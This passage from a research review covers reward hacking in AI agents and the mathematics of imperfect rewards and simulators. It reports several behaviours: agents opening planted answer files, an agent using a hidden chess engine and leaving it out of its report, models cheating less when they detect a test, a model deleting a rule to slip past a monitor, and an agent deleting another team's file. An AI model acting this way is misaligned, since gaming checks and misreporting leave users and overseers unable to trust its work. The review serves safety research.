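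Training data that looked much less like the test worked better. The researchers wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. The assistant has no tools and is not tempted to do anything itself. After training on 3 million tokens (word fragments) of these conversations, the model did as well on the original test as with 85 million tokens of test-like examples, and better in an audit. The quality of the advice was crucial. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out the step in which a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles.

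They also found a gap like the one in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment. Most of the earlier safety training was conversations without tools. Adding tool descriptions to these conversations made the model behave better as an agent, even though the tools didn't help with the task. A small change that makes training more like the model's later work can therefore help, as adding a few levels with a moved coin did in CoinRun.

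### Measuring hacks with planted answers

Researchers usually measure how often agents hack by having people or language models read records of the agents' work. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that language-model judges were highly effective in clear cases and that extra hidden tests added little. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) introduced a different method, which plants a shortcut in a text game and records whether the agent takes it.

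*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) applied it to 89 realistic programming and command-line tasks. Each sandbox contained a folder called "admin" with the correct solution and the tests, as if someone had left them there by mistake. A program recorded every time an agent opened or changed these files. Five agents attempted every task once under each of five sets of instructions, and the table shows the share of runs in which an agent opened or changed the files.

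| Model | No warning | "Avoid any hacking vulnerability" | "Avoid any information leak" | "Do not access solutions or tests" | "Don't read the admin folder" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

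(The column headings paraphrase the instructions.)

For four of the models, a vague warning cut the hacking rate roughly in half, and a warning that named the kind of problem cut it much further. Roth and colleagues consider the vague warning the most realistic case, because a developer who knew about the leak would remove it. Gemini hacked more often with the vague warning than without one, but each task was run only once, so the increase could be due to chance. Its behaviour under the explicit bans is harder to dismiss. GLM-5.2 wrote that running the files was allowed because the last instruction banned only reading them.

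*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and found similar limits to instructions. The strictest prompt, which threatened automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under it. Some of the remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the test equipment, which suggests that banning one shortcut can lead an agent to try another.

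Roth and colleagues' rates are a lower bound on all hacking because the program detects only the planted shortcut. But it records access regardless of intent. In one run, Gemini wrote that it had opened a test file by accident, but then used what it found there. Agents hacked more on harder tasks, and half of the first hacks came in the first quarter of a run, so many agents looked at the answers before making much of an attempt.

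Four of the models Roth and colleagues tested cheated on 78 to 100% of tasks in ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions, but on at most 2% in EvilGenie. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often in Roth and colleagues' tasks but least often in ImpossibleBench. If each model had a single general tendency to cheat, the models should rank in roughly the same order on each benchmark. Whether an agent cheats evidently depends a great deal on which shortcut is available and how the task describes it.

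### When a shortcut counts as a hack

*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) examines how much can depend on a few words. In an earlier experiment by Dean Valentine, OpenAI's Astra model had to play chess against a strong program. The prompt described this as a test of "your ability to play chess", and only a win counted. The sandbox also contained a chess engine, which the prompt did not mention.

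When Hoang repeated the experiment, Astra used the engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never disclosed the engine use in its final report. Hoang then changed the phrase to "your own ability" and linked it to a definition requiring the judgements and decisions to come from the model's own thinking. The definition did not mention engines or forbid any tool. In five games, Astra read the definition first, never used the engine, and lost every time.

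Hoang then tried 41 shorter wordings, three times each, and tested the five most promising in ten new games to guard against the optimizer's curse. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" reduced engine use to one game in ten. A definition that consisted of "Your own knowledge" reduced it to three in ten. The samples are small, but the difference from 20 out of 20 is too large to be chance.

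Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* defines reward hacking as exploiting a loophole to complete a task without showing the capability that the task was meant to measure. By that definition, Astra's engine games were hacks, because they measured the engine's chess ability rather than Astra's. Hoang argues that Astra had not knowingly broken a rule, because a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability. That is a fair point about what Astra understood, but the definition doesn't depend on how the model interpreted the prompt.

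Benchmarks often merge the question of whether a score measures what the designer wanted with the question of whether the agent disregarded what the designer wanted. The second depends on what the agent could have known, and what the agent reports is some evidence. In one run without a warning on Roth and colleagues' tasks, Claude Opus 5 used the planted files, then told the user that it had read the full solution and offered to start again without it. The designer would still have to discard the score, but a user who reads that report has not been misled. It is more troubling that Astra did not mention the engine than that it used the engine.

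In a comment on Hoang's post, Brendan Long objected that clearer wording is a poor defence because users need to know in advance that the AI will do what they intend. Hoang could search for a wording that worked because the exploit was already known. If nobody has noticed an exploit, the developer can only use something like Roth and colleagues' vague warning, under which even the four better-behaved models cheated in 12 to 25% of runs.

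### Whether newer models cheat less

In December 2026, several news outlets reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat much less (e.g., Cawley, 2026, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*). The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. The tracker gives 20 models a reward-hacking score, which is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

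According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), the scenarios use 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary to get the job done. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. The table combines rates from the tracker and from two press accounts, Faisal's article and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

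| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These numbers support a comparison between developers, but they don't establish that cheating has declined over time. The two Gemini 4 models cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is consistent with a decline, but the models may also differ in size and purpose. Showing a decline would require testing successive versions of comparable models on the same scenarios.

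A low cheating rate may also partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher who posts as peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 an obvious opportunity to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%.

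peralice describes these results as tentative. They come from one environment, and Fable 5.2 cheated less than its predecessor even without the added line. But Fable 5.2 also exploited weaknesses in an ordinary programming task, one that nobody had designed as a trap. If a model behaves better when it thinks someone is testing it, benchmark scores will be too optimistic about its behaviour at work, and this is the same error as trusting a policy's score in the simulator it trained in. Anthropic acknowledges a related failure in its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, where it says that its audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour that severe.

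*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of problem to the CoinRun agent running past the coin. A model can give the right answers in training because it is trying to please its grader. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* lists as an open question what such a model would do without a clear grader.

### Confining the hack to parameters that can be removed

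Developers often try to stop hacking during training with a monitor, a program or second model that reads each attempt and flags suspected cheating. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) show how lowering the reward for flagged attempts can go wrong.

Researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a language model, on a number puzzle in which it must combine a list of integers into an expression that equals a target, using each integer once. The model returns its solution along with a copy of the test, so it can pass by changing the test. A monitor for cheating caught every attempt that replaced the test with one that always passes, but it missed every other kind of hack. When training penalized the hacks that the monitor caught, the model stopped replacing the test and learned to delete the rule about using each integer once. It did this in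 about 26% of attempts, and a developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no cheating.

The penalty had made the monitor part of the reward, so the monitor's blind spot became one more error for training to find. Ward and colleagues' method, GRAFT, leaves the reward alone and uses the monitor to decide which parameters should learn from each attempt:

1. The developer adds two small groups of new parameters to the model, a "retain" group and a "forget" group. The original parameters no longer change.
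2. The model attempts tasks with both groups switched on, and the monitor flags the hacks it detects.
3. Unflagged attempts update both groups. Flagged attempts update only the forget group, with double weight.
4. The model also practises separate tasks that can't be hacked, with only the retain group switched on, so that it learns to work without the other group.
5. After training, the developer deletes the forget group.

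A flagged hack still earns full reward, so training doesn't push the model toward hacks that the monitor would miss. The model keeps using the obvious hack, and most of what it learns about cheating ends up in the parameters that the developer will delete.

In the number puzzle, the model used the obvious hack in up to 38% of attempts before the deletion, and hacking of every kind fell almost to zero afterwards. In a version where cheating was impossible, the model also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than it had before training. Deleting parameters was not enough by itself. When Ward and colleagues let every attempt update both groups and then deleted the forget group, the model still hacked in roughly 22% of attempts.

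Inoculation prompting reduced hacking in this experiment, but some remained after the researchers removed the prompt. It did as well as GRAFT in a variant where only half of the puzzles could be hacked. These results don't conflict with MacDiarmid and colleagues' results, because they measured whether misbehaviour spread to other situations, while Ward and colleagues measured whether the hack itself remained.

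The researchers also trained a much smaller model (135 million parameters) in six toy environments. In one, the model answered simple questions and earned a bonus for using any of four emphatic words, but the monitor detected only three of them. With a penalty, the model learned to use the fourth word all the time. GRAFT avoided this sort of outcome in all six environments, although in this one it also needed a penalty, applied only when the model practised with the retain group alone.

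In a larger test, the researchers trained a model with 32 billion parameters to imitate stronger models' coding records, some of which contained hacks. With GRAFT, the model never hacked, even when prompts encouraged it to, and it solved as many tasks as a model trained on perfectly filtered records. The test didn't include reinforcement learning, so the model had no chance to discover new hacks.

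Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, a summary of the same work, that they tested only small models and simple monitors. The monitor in the number puzzle always catches one hack and always misses the others, whereas a language model that reads long records of an agent's work will make less predictable mistakes. GRAFT also depends on the monitor catching a hack that the model uses often, or one that resembles those it misses. If the monitor never flags the hack that earns the most reward, training on that hack updates both groups, and the retain group may learn it along with the honest skills.

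*Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes an attempt at gradient routing without examples of detected hacks. The researcher uses invented pairs of honest and dishonest answers to start the forget group with a bias towards cheating. This suppressed about 63% of the hacking.

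## What can be proved about imperfect rewards and simulators

Penalties, monitors and extra data all limit the damage that an imperfect reward or simulator can do. Theorems show that when an agent has a wide choice of policies, it is essentially impossible to find an inaccurate reward or simulator that could never mislead it. Other theorems put an upper limit on the harm an inaccurate simulator can do.

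### Reversed rankings

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward hackable if they rank some two policies, π and π′, in opposite orders:

J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′)

Switching from π′ to π raises an agent's proxy return and lowers its true return. A pair of policies with equal returns under only one of the two rewards doesn't count.

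In their example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each clean room. The table compares two proxies that leave something out.

| Rooms cleaned | True return | Proxy that counts the attic and bedroom | Proxy that counts only the attic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |

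The attic-only proxy is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. The proxy that counts two rooms ignores the kitchen, but it never reverses the true reward's ranking of any two of the eight possible combinations of clean rooms.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the same definition to simulators. A simulator and reality are exploitable if, with the same reward function, they rank two policies in opposite orders. Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step until it falls and nothing afterwards. In reality, it has a 1% chance of falling at each step if it takes long strides and never falls if it takes short ones, but the simulator swaps these probabilities. With γ = 0.9, the expected discounted return in the simulator is 10 for long strides and about 9.2 for short ones, and in reality it is the reverse.

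### Why a safe proxy is so rare

The main theorem concerns policy sets that contain an open set. This means that the agent can use at least one policy along with every policy that differs from it by a small enough change in the action probabilities. The theorem also excludes trivial cases, in which every policy earns the same return. For any two non-trivial return functions J₁ and J₂ on such a set, one of these must be true:

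- J₁ and J₂ are equivalent, meaning that they rank all the policies in the same order.
- Some pair of policies has J₁(π) > J₁(π′) and J₂(π) < J₂(π′).

A proxy reward that never reverses the true reward's ranking of two policies must rank every policy exactly as the true reward does. Skalse and colleagues proved this for pairs of reward functions, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extended the result to pairs of simulators.

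The cleaning robot example shows why small changes in probability matter. If the robot can choose at random, it could clean the attic half the time and otherwise do nothing. This policy earns 0.5 under both the true reward and the two-room proxy. Always cleaning the kitchen earns 1 under the true reward and 0 under the proxy, so the proxy reverses the ranking of these two policies, even though it reversed no rankings among the eight fixed choices.

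The proof for simulators uses gradients. The gradient of J at a policy is the direction in which a small change to the action probabilities raises J fastest. Suppose raising one probability, x, increases both the real and the simulated return by 1 per unit, and raising another, y, increases only the simulated return, by 0.2 per unit. Increasing x by 0.01 and reducing y by 0.1 then raises the real return by 0.01 and lowers the simulated return by 0.01, so the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair.

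A small policy change can raise the simulated return while lowering the real one wherever the gradients of the two returns point in different directions. Avoiding such reversals requires the gradients to point the same way everywhere. In that case, policies with equal real returns also have equal simulated returns, and any change that raises one return raises the other, so both returns rank policies identically. Checking a small region is enough, because each return J is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, and the gradients of two such functions can't be aligned in one region and unaligned in another.

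The theorem still applies to the set of all policies whose return is close to the best, and to the set of all almost deterministic policies. It doesn't strictly apply to every neural network. A network with fewer parameters than the environment has states can't make every small change to its action probabilities, so its policies don't contain an open set. A reversed pair is then not guaranteed to exist, but that doesn't make one unlikely.

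### Choosing from a finite list of policies

Safe reward proxies can exist when an engineer only needs to choose from a fixed list of policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite list and any true reward, there is a non-trivial proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward but never reverses its ranking of two policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing condition, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one straight line.

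The proof gradually turns the true reward into its opposite and stops when the ranking of two policies first changes. The two policies tie at that point, because their returns change smoothly and must become equal before the ranking can reverse. In the cleaning robot example, a designer could lower the kitchen's reward from 1 to 0 without reversing any ranking of the eight combinations. If the kitchen's reward became negative, the proxy would favour leaving the kitchen dirty.

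This theorem shows only that a safe proxy exists, not that a particular designer's proxy is safe. If the bedroom were truly worth 1.5 and the kitchen 2, a proxy of 1 for each room would be safe. If the kitchen were worth 3, the same proxy would favour cleaning the attic and bedroom, together worth 2.5, over cleaning the kitchen.

The proof doesn't work for simulators. A reward can be any number, but transition probabilities must lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so a simulator can't be negated the way a reward can. The return also depends on transition probabilities in a more complicated way than it depends on rewards.

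*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a counterexample in which a robot is equally likely to start in either of two rooms. The right action earns 1 per step and differs between the rooms. One policy is always right, one is always wrong, and one takes the same action everywhere, so it is right in only one room. However a simulator moves the robot between the rooms, the policy that is always right ranks first and the one that is always wrong ranks last. Every simulator therefore ranks the policies correctly, so none can be both safe and different from reality in its ranking. The counterexample disproves the general guarantee, but it gives engineers little cause for alarm. Whether some extra condition would restore the guarantee is an open question.

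### Turning a simulator error into a reward error

Any reversal caused by a wrong simulator could also be caused by a wrong reward in a perfect simulator. Suppose the simulator wrongly favours π′ over π. A new reward function can give each state and action a reward equal to

F_π′(s, a) − F_π(s, a),

where F is the discounted visit count in reality. This rewards whatever π′ does more often than π. The return of π′ under this reward exceeds that of π by the sum of the squared differences in visit counts, which is always positive. The new reward therefore favours π′ while the true reward favours π, so the two are hackable.

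The reverse isn't true. Suppose one policy always presses button A and another always presses button B. The true reward is 1 for each press of A, but the proxy gives 1 for each press of B. The proxy therefore ranks the policies in the wrong order. No error in the simulated physics could do this, because neither the policies nor the true reward depends on what happens after a press.

### When a reversal matters

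A reversed pair may do no harm. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts policies that are good by the true reward but bad by the proxy, even if training on the proxy would never find them. For example, a dishwashing robot is very unlikely to discover how to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that its reward function would undervalue this. They also stress that a hackable proxy doesn't always lead to hacking. They advise limiting the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and validating a policy trained on a learned reward before using it.

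A designer can also ask for a weaker guarantee. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to just two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under a repaired proxy, and proves, under its assumptions, that the proxy doesn't reverse their ranking. Laidlaw and colleagues' work on correlated proxies makes the same comparison with a reference policy.

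*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* measures the size of the reversal when a simulator ranks two policies in the wrong order. A simulator is ε-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, one is better by more than ε in reality and the other is better by more than ε in the simulator. With a suitable ε, an engineer can ignore small reversals and look for conditions that rule out large ones.

### The simulation lemma

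Those conditions come from the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002. It limits the difference between a policy's simulated return and its real return. Let δ be the simulator's one-step error, the largest share of probability that it assigns to the wrong next states for any state and action. If the rewards are correct and lie between 0 and 1, then

|J_sim(π) − J_real(π)| ≤ γδ / (1 − γ)².

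The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps that contribute much to the return. It is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

The original proof adds a new error of δ at every step. With δ = 0.01, it treats 200% of the probability as misplaced after 200 steps, which is impossible. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, keep track of what the simulator still gets right:

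1. At each step, the simulator and reality keep at least a share 1 − δ of the probability on which they agreed before.
2. After t steps, they still agree on at least (1 − δ)^t of it. With δ = 0.01 and t = 200, this is 13%.
3. The part on which they agree earns the same reward in both, and the rest can make a difference of at most 1 per step.
4. Adding up γ^t × (1 − (1 − δ)^t) over all steps gives the new bound:

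|J_sim(π) − J_real(π)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

The table gives the largest possible error in the return. The highest possible return is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99.

| One-step error, δ | γ = 0.9, original bound | γ = 0.9, new bound | γ = 0.99, original bound | γ = 0.99, new bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.05 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 495 | 83.2 |

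The example of the robot with long and short strides reaches the new bound exactly, so no tighter general bound is possible. At γ = 0.99, the robot's long strides earn a return of 100 in the simulator but only about 50 in reality, because the 1% error that hardly mattered over 10 steps has a much larger effect over 100 steps.

The lemma also limits the loss from choosing the policy with the highest simulated return. That policy's real return is below the best possible real return by at most twice the bound, because in the worst case the simulator overestimates the chosen policy's return by the full bound and underestimates the best policy's return by the same amount. With δ = 0.01, the loss is at most 1.7 out of 10 when γ = 0.9, but it could be as much as 99.5 out of 100 when γ = 0.99, which makes the guarantee almost worthless.

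### How far ahead it is safe to plan

The safe horizon follows from the new bound, B. If reality favours π by more than ε and the simulator favours π′ by more than ε, the simulator's errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2ε. Each error is at most B, so this can't happen if B ≤ ε. Setting B = ε and solving for the effective horizon gives the longest one that is guaranteed to be safe:

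H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

If a designer accepts reversals of up to ε = 1, the most the agent can earn in one step, the formula simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ. With a one-step error of 1%, the safe horizon is 11 steps, just enough for γ = 0.9. For γ = 0.99, which corresponds to a horizon of 100 steps, the error must be no more than about 0.01%. Planning ten times as far ahead therefore requires a simulator about a hundred times as accurate. A robot that makes 50 decisions a second would take 100 steps in two seconds.

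The guaranteed limit on reversals is often far above the largest reversal that actually occurs. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a three-state example with γ = 0.9. A simulator with δ = 0.81 produced a largest reversal of 0.66, while the theorem could rule out only reversals above 8.79. A more accurate simulator, with δ = 0.64, produced a larger reversal of 4.35, with a limit of 8.52. So δ limits the worst case but can be a poor guide to which of two simulators is safer.

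δ is also hard to measure, because it is the worst error for any state and action. A learned simulator can be accurate on all its recordings and still have a δ close to 1 because of an error somewhere else. The Doom agent found errors of this kind when it made fireballs disappear. For a robot with continuous positions, a simulator that always places a foot a millimetre away from its real position has a δ of 1, because it never predicts exactly the right state. The safe-horizon theorem covers only finite sets of states. Lobel and Parr point to work by Kavosh Asadi and colleagues that uses a different measure of error for smoothly varying dynamics.

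### Measuring the bias with more simulators

An engineer who uses domain randomisation can estimate some overfitting without knowing δ, by comparing policies across many simulators. Muratore and colleagues give a formula for the simulation optimisation bias, the robotics version of the optimizer's curse. Let J(π) be a policy's average return over the full range of simulators, and let Ĵₙ(π) be its average over n simulators drawn at random from that range. The bias is

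E[max over π of Ĵₙ(π)] − max over π of J(π).

The bias is how far the best sampled score exceeds, on average, the best return any policy could achieve over the full range. It is never negative, because the policy that is best over the full range is always available and its sampled score equals its true return on average. The highest sampled score must therefore be at least as high on average.

Suppose half of all floors are slippery and half are rough. One gait earns 10 on slippery floors and 0 on rough ones, and another does the opposite, so each averages 5 across all floors. With one sampled floor, the better gait always scores 10, which is 5 above its true average, so the bias is 5. With two, both floors are the same type half the time, so the best score averages 7.5 and the bias falls to 2.5. With 100, the bias is about 0.4.

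In most problems, the chosen policy is also worse than the truly best one. Muratore and colleagues call this shortfall the optimality gap. The total disappointment is the bias plus the gap. They prove that the expected best score never rises when a simulator is added, and use an estimate of the gap to decide when to stop training. Their algorithm, SPOTA, works as follows:

1. It trains a candidate policy in a random set of simulators.
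2. It draws several new sets and trains a reference policy in each, starting from the candidate.
3. It runs the candidate in the same new simulators and measures how much more the reference policies earn.
4. It calculates an upper confidence limit for the average difference. If this is above a chosen threshold, the process starts again with more simulators. Otherwise, training stops.

The estimate tends to be too high because each reference policy has an advantage in the simulators where it trained. This makes the stopping rule cautious, as long as the learning algorithm finds good reference policies. Poor reference policies can make the candidate look better than it is.

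Muratore and colleagues tested SPOTA on a plate that tilts to balance a ball and a cart that balances a pole. Policies trained in a single simulator failed in all but two of the real trials with the ball and in every trial with the pole. SPOTA's policies usually worked on the real devices, but so did those from EPOpt, an earlier method that uses domain randomisation without SPOTA's stopping rule. The experiment therefore supports domain randomisation more than the stopping rule.

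SPOTA also must train many policies that nobody will use, and its estimate is valid only if reality lies within the range of simulators. Drawing more simulators from the wrong range reduces the bias but does not improve the policy in reality. *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) addresses this by adjusting the range based on the policy's returns on the real device.

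*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) proves a theorem for the case where reality does lie within the range of simulators. It compares the best policy for the real environment with an ideal policy trained by domain randomisation, which has a memory and so can adapt to the conditions it meets. If the set of simulators is finite or varies smoothly, the ideal policy's total loss relative to the best policy grows more slowly than the length of the task, so the average loss per step approaches zero in long tasks.

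### Preparing for the worst dynamics

A robust Markov decision process replaces the single transition rule with a set of possible rules, 𝒯, and looks for the policy with the best worst case:

maximise over π the minimum over T in 𝒯 of J_T(π)

If the real dynamics belong to the set, this worst-case score is a guaranteed minimum for the real return rather than an optimistic estimate of it. According to *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026), a common way to build the set is to estimate each transition probability from data and allow it to be wrong by up to a fixed amount.

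The guarantee means giving up some reward. In the earlier example of three gaits and ten values of friction, a robust robot would choose the careful gait. At nine of the values, this gait scores 20 points less than the gait with the best average, but it is the only one with which the robot never falls.

The set may also contain combinations of probabilities that could never occur. If each probability can vary independently, the worst case may make every stretch of floor as slippery as possible at once. Nikulski and colleagues call worst-case planning overly pessimistic because it treats the environment as an opponent.

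Domain randomisation avoids this by averaging over the set, and EPOpt is a compromise that gives more weight to difficult simulators. In Muratore and colleagues' simulated tests, EPOpt did better than the alternatives in some hard conditions, such as low friction, but somewhat worse in normal ones.

### Varying the reward and dynamics together

Robust planning usually assumes a fixed reward, whereas successor features assume fixed dynamics and allow the reward to change. They predict how much of each feature a policy will encounter, such as steps taken or goals reached, with later encounters counting for less. Multiplying these amounts by the new reward weights and adding the results gives the policy's new return without further training. If the dynamics change, for example because the floor becomes slippery, the predicted amounts are wrong.

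Nikulski and colleagues add a second set of weights for the dynamics, so that a network can adjust its predictions to both sets. They tested the method on a 3-by-4 grid, where one exit gave the agent 1 point and another took 1 point away. Every step carried a small penalty, and the agent sometimes slipped sideways. They trained the full method on four combinations of step penalty and slipperiness, then tested it on 620, giving it the correct weights each time.

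They compared it with two restricted versions of their own method and with an earlier method, USFA, which trained on the same four combinations but had no weights for the dynamics.

| Method | Average error in predicted return | Squares where it chose the best action |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.063 | 93.6% |
| USFA | 0.131 | 86.7% |
| Trained with varied rewards only | 0.186 | 86.8% |
| Trained with varied dynamics only | 0.263 | 91.3% |

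The version trained only on varied dynamics made the worst predictions but the second-best action choices. An error in the predicted return matters only if it changes which action looks best. Similarly, a simulator can be inaccurate without reversing a ranking.

The method is robust only in the sense that it adapts to dynamics it is given, whereas a robust Markov decision process protects against unknown dynamics. In another experiment, the agent had to estimate the weights itself, and it adapted much faster than an agent that learned from scratch.

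Nikulski and colleagues also prove a limit on the loss when the new dynamics differ from the reference ones, but this limit grows with the cube of the effective horizon. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, one term alone can reach 1,800 times the mismatch in the dynamics. Two policies' returns can't differ by more than 20 under these conditions, so the limit is uninformative once the mismatch exceeds about 0.011. The experiments also used features supplied by hand, and finding suitable ones for a robot is still an unsolved part of the method.
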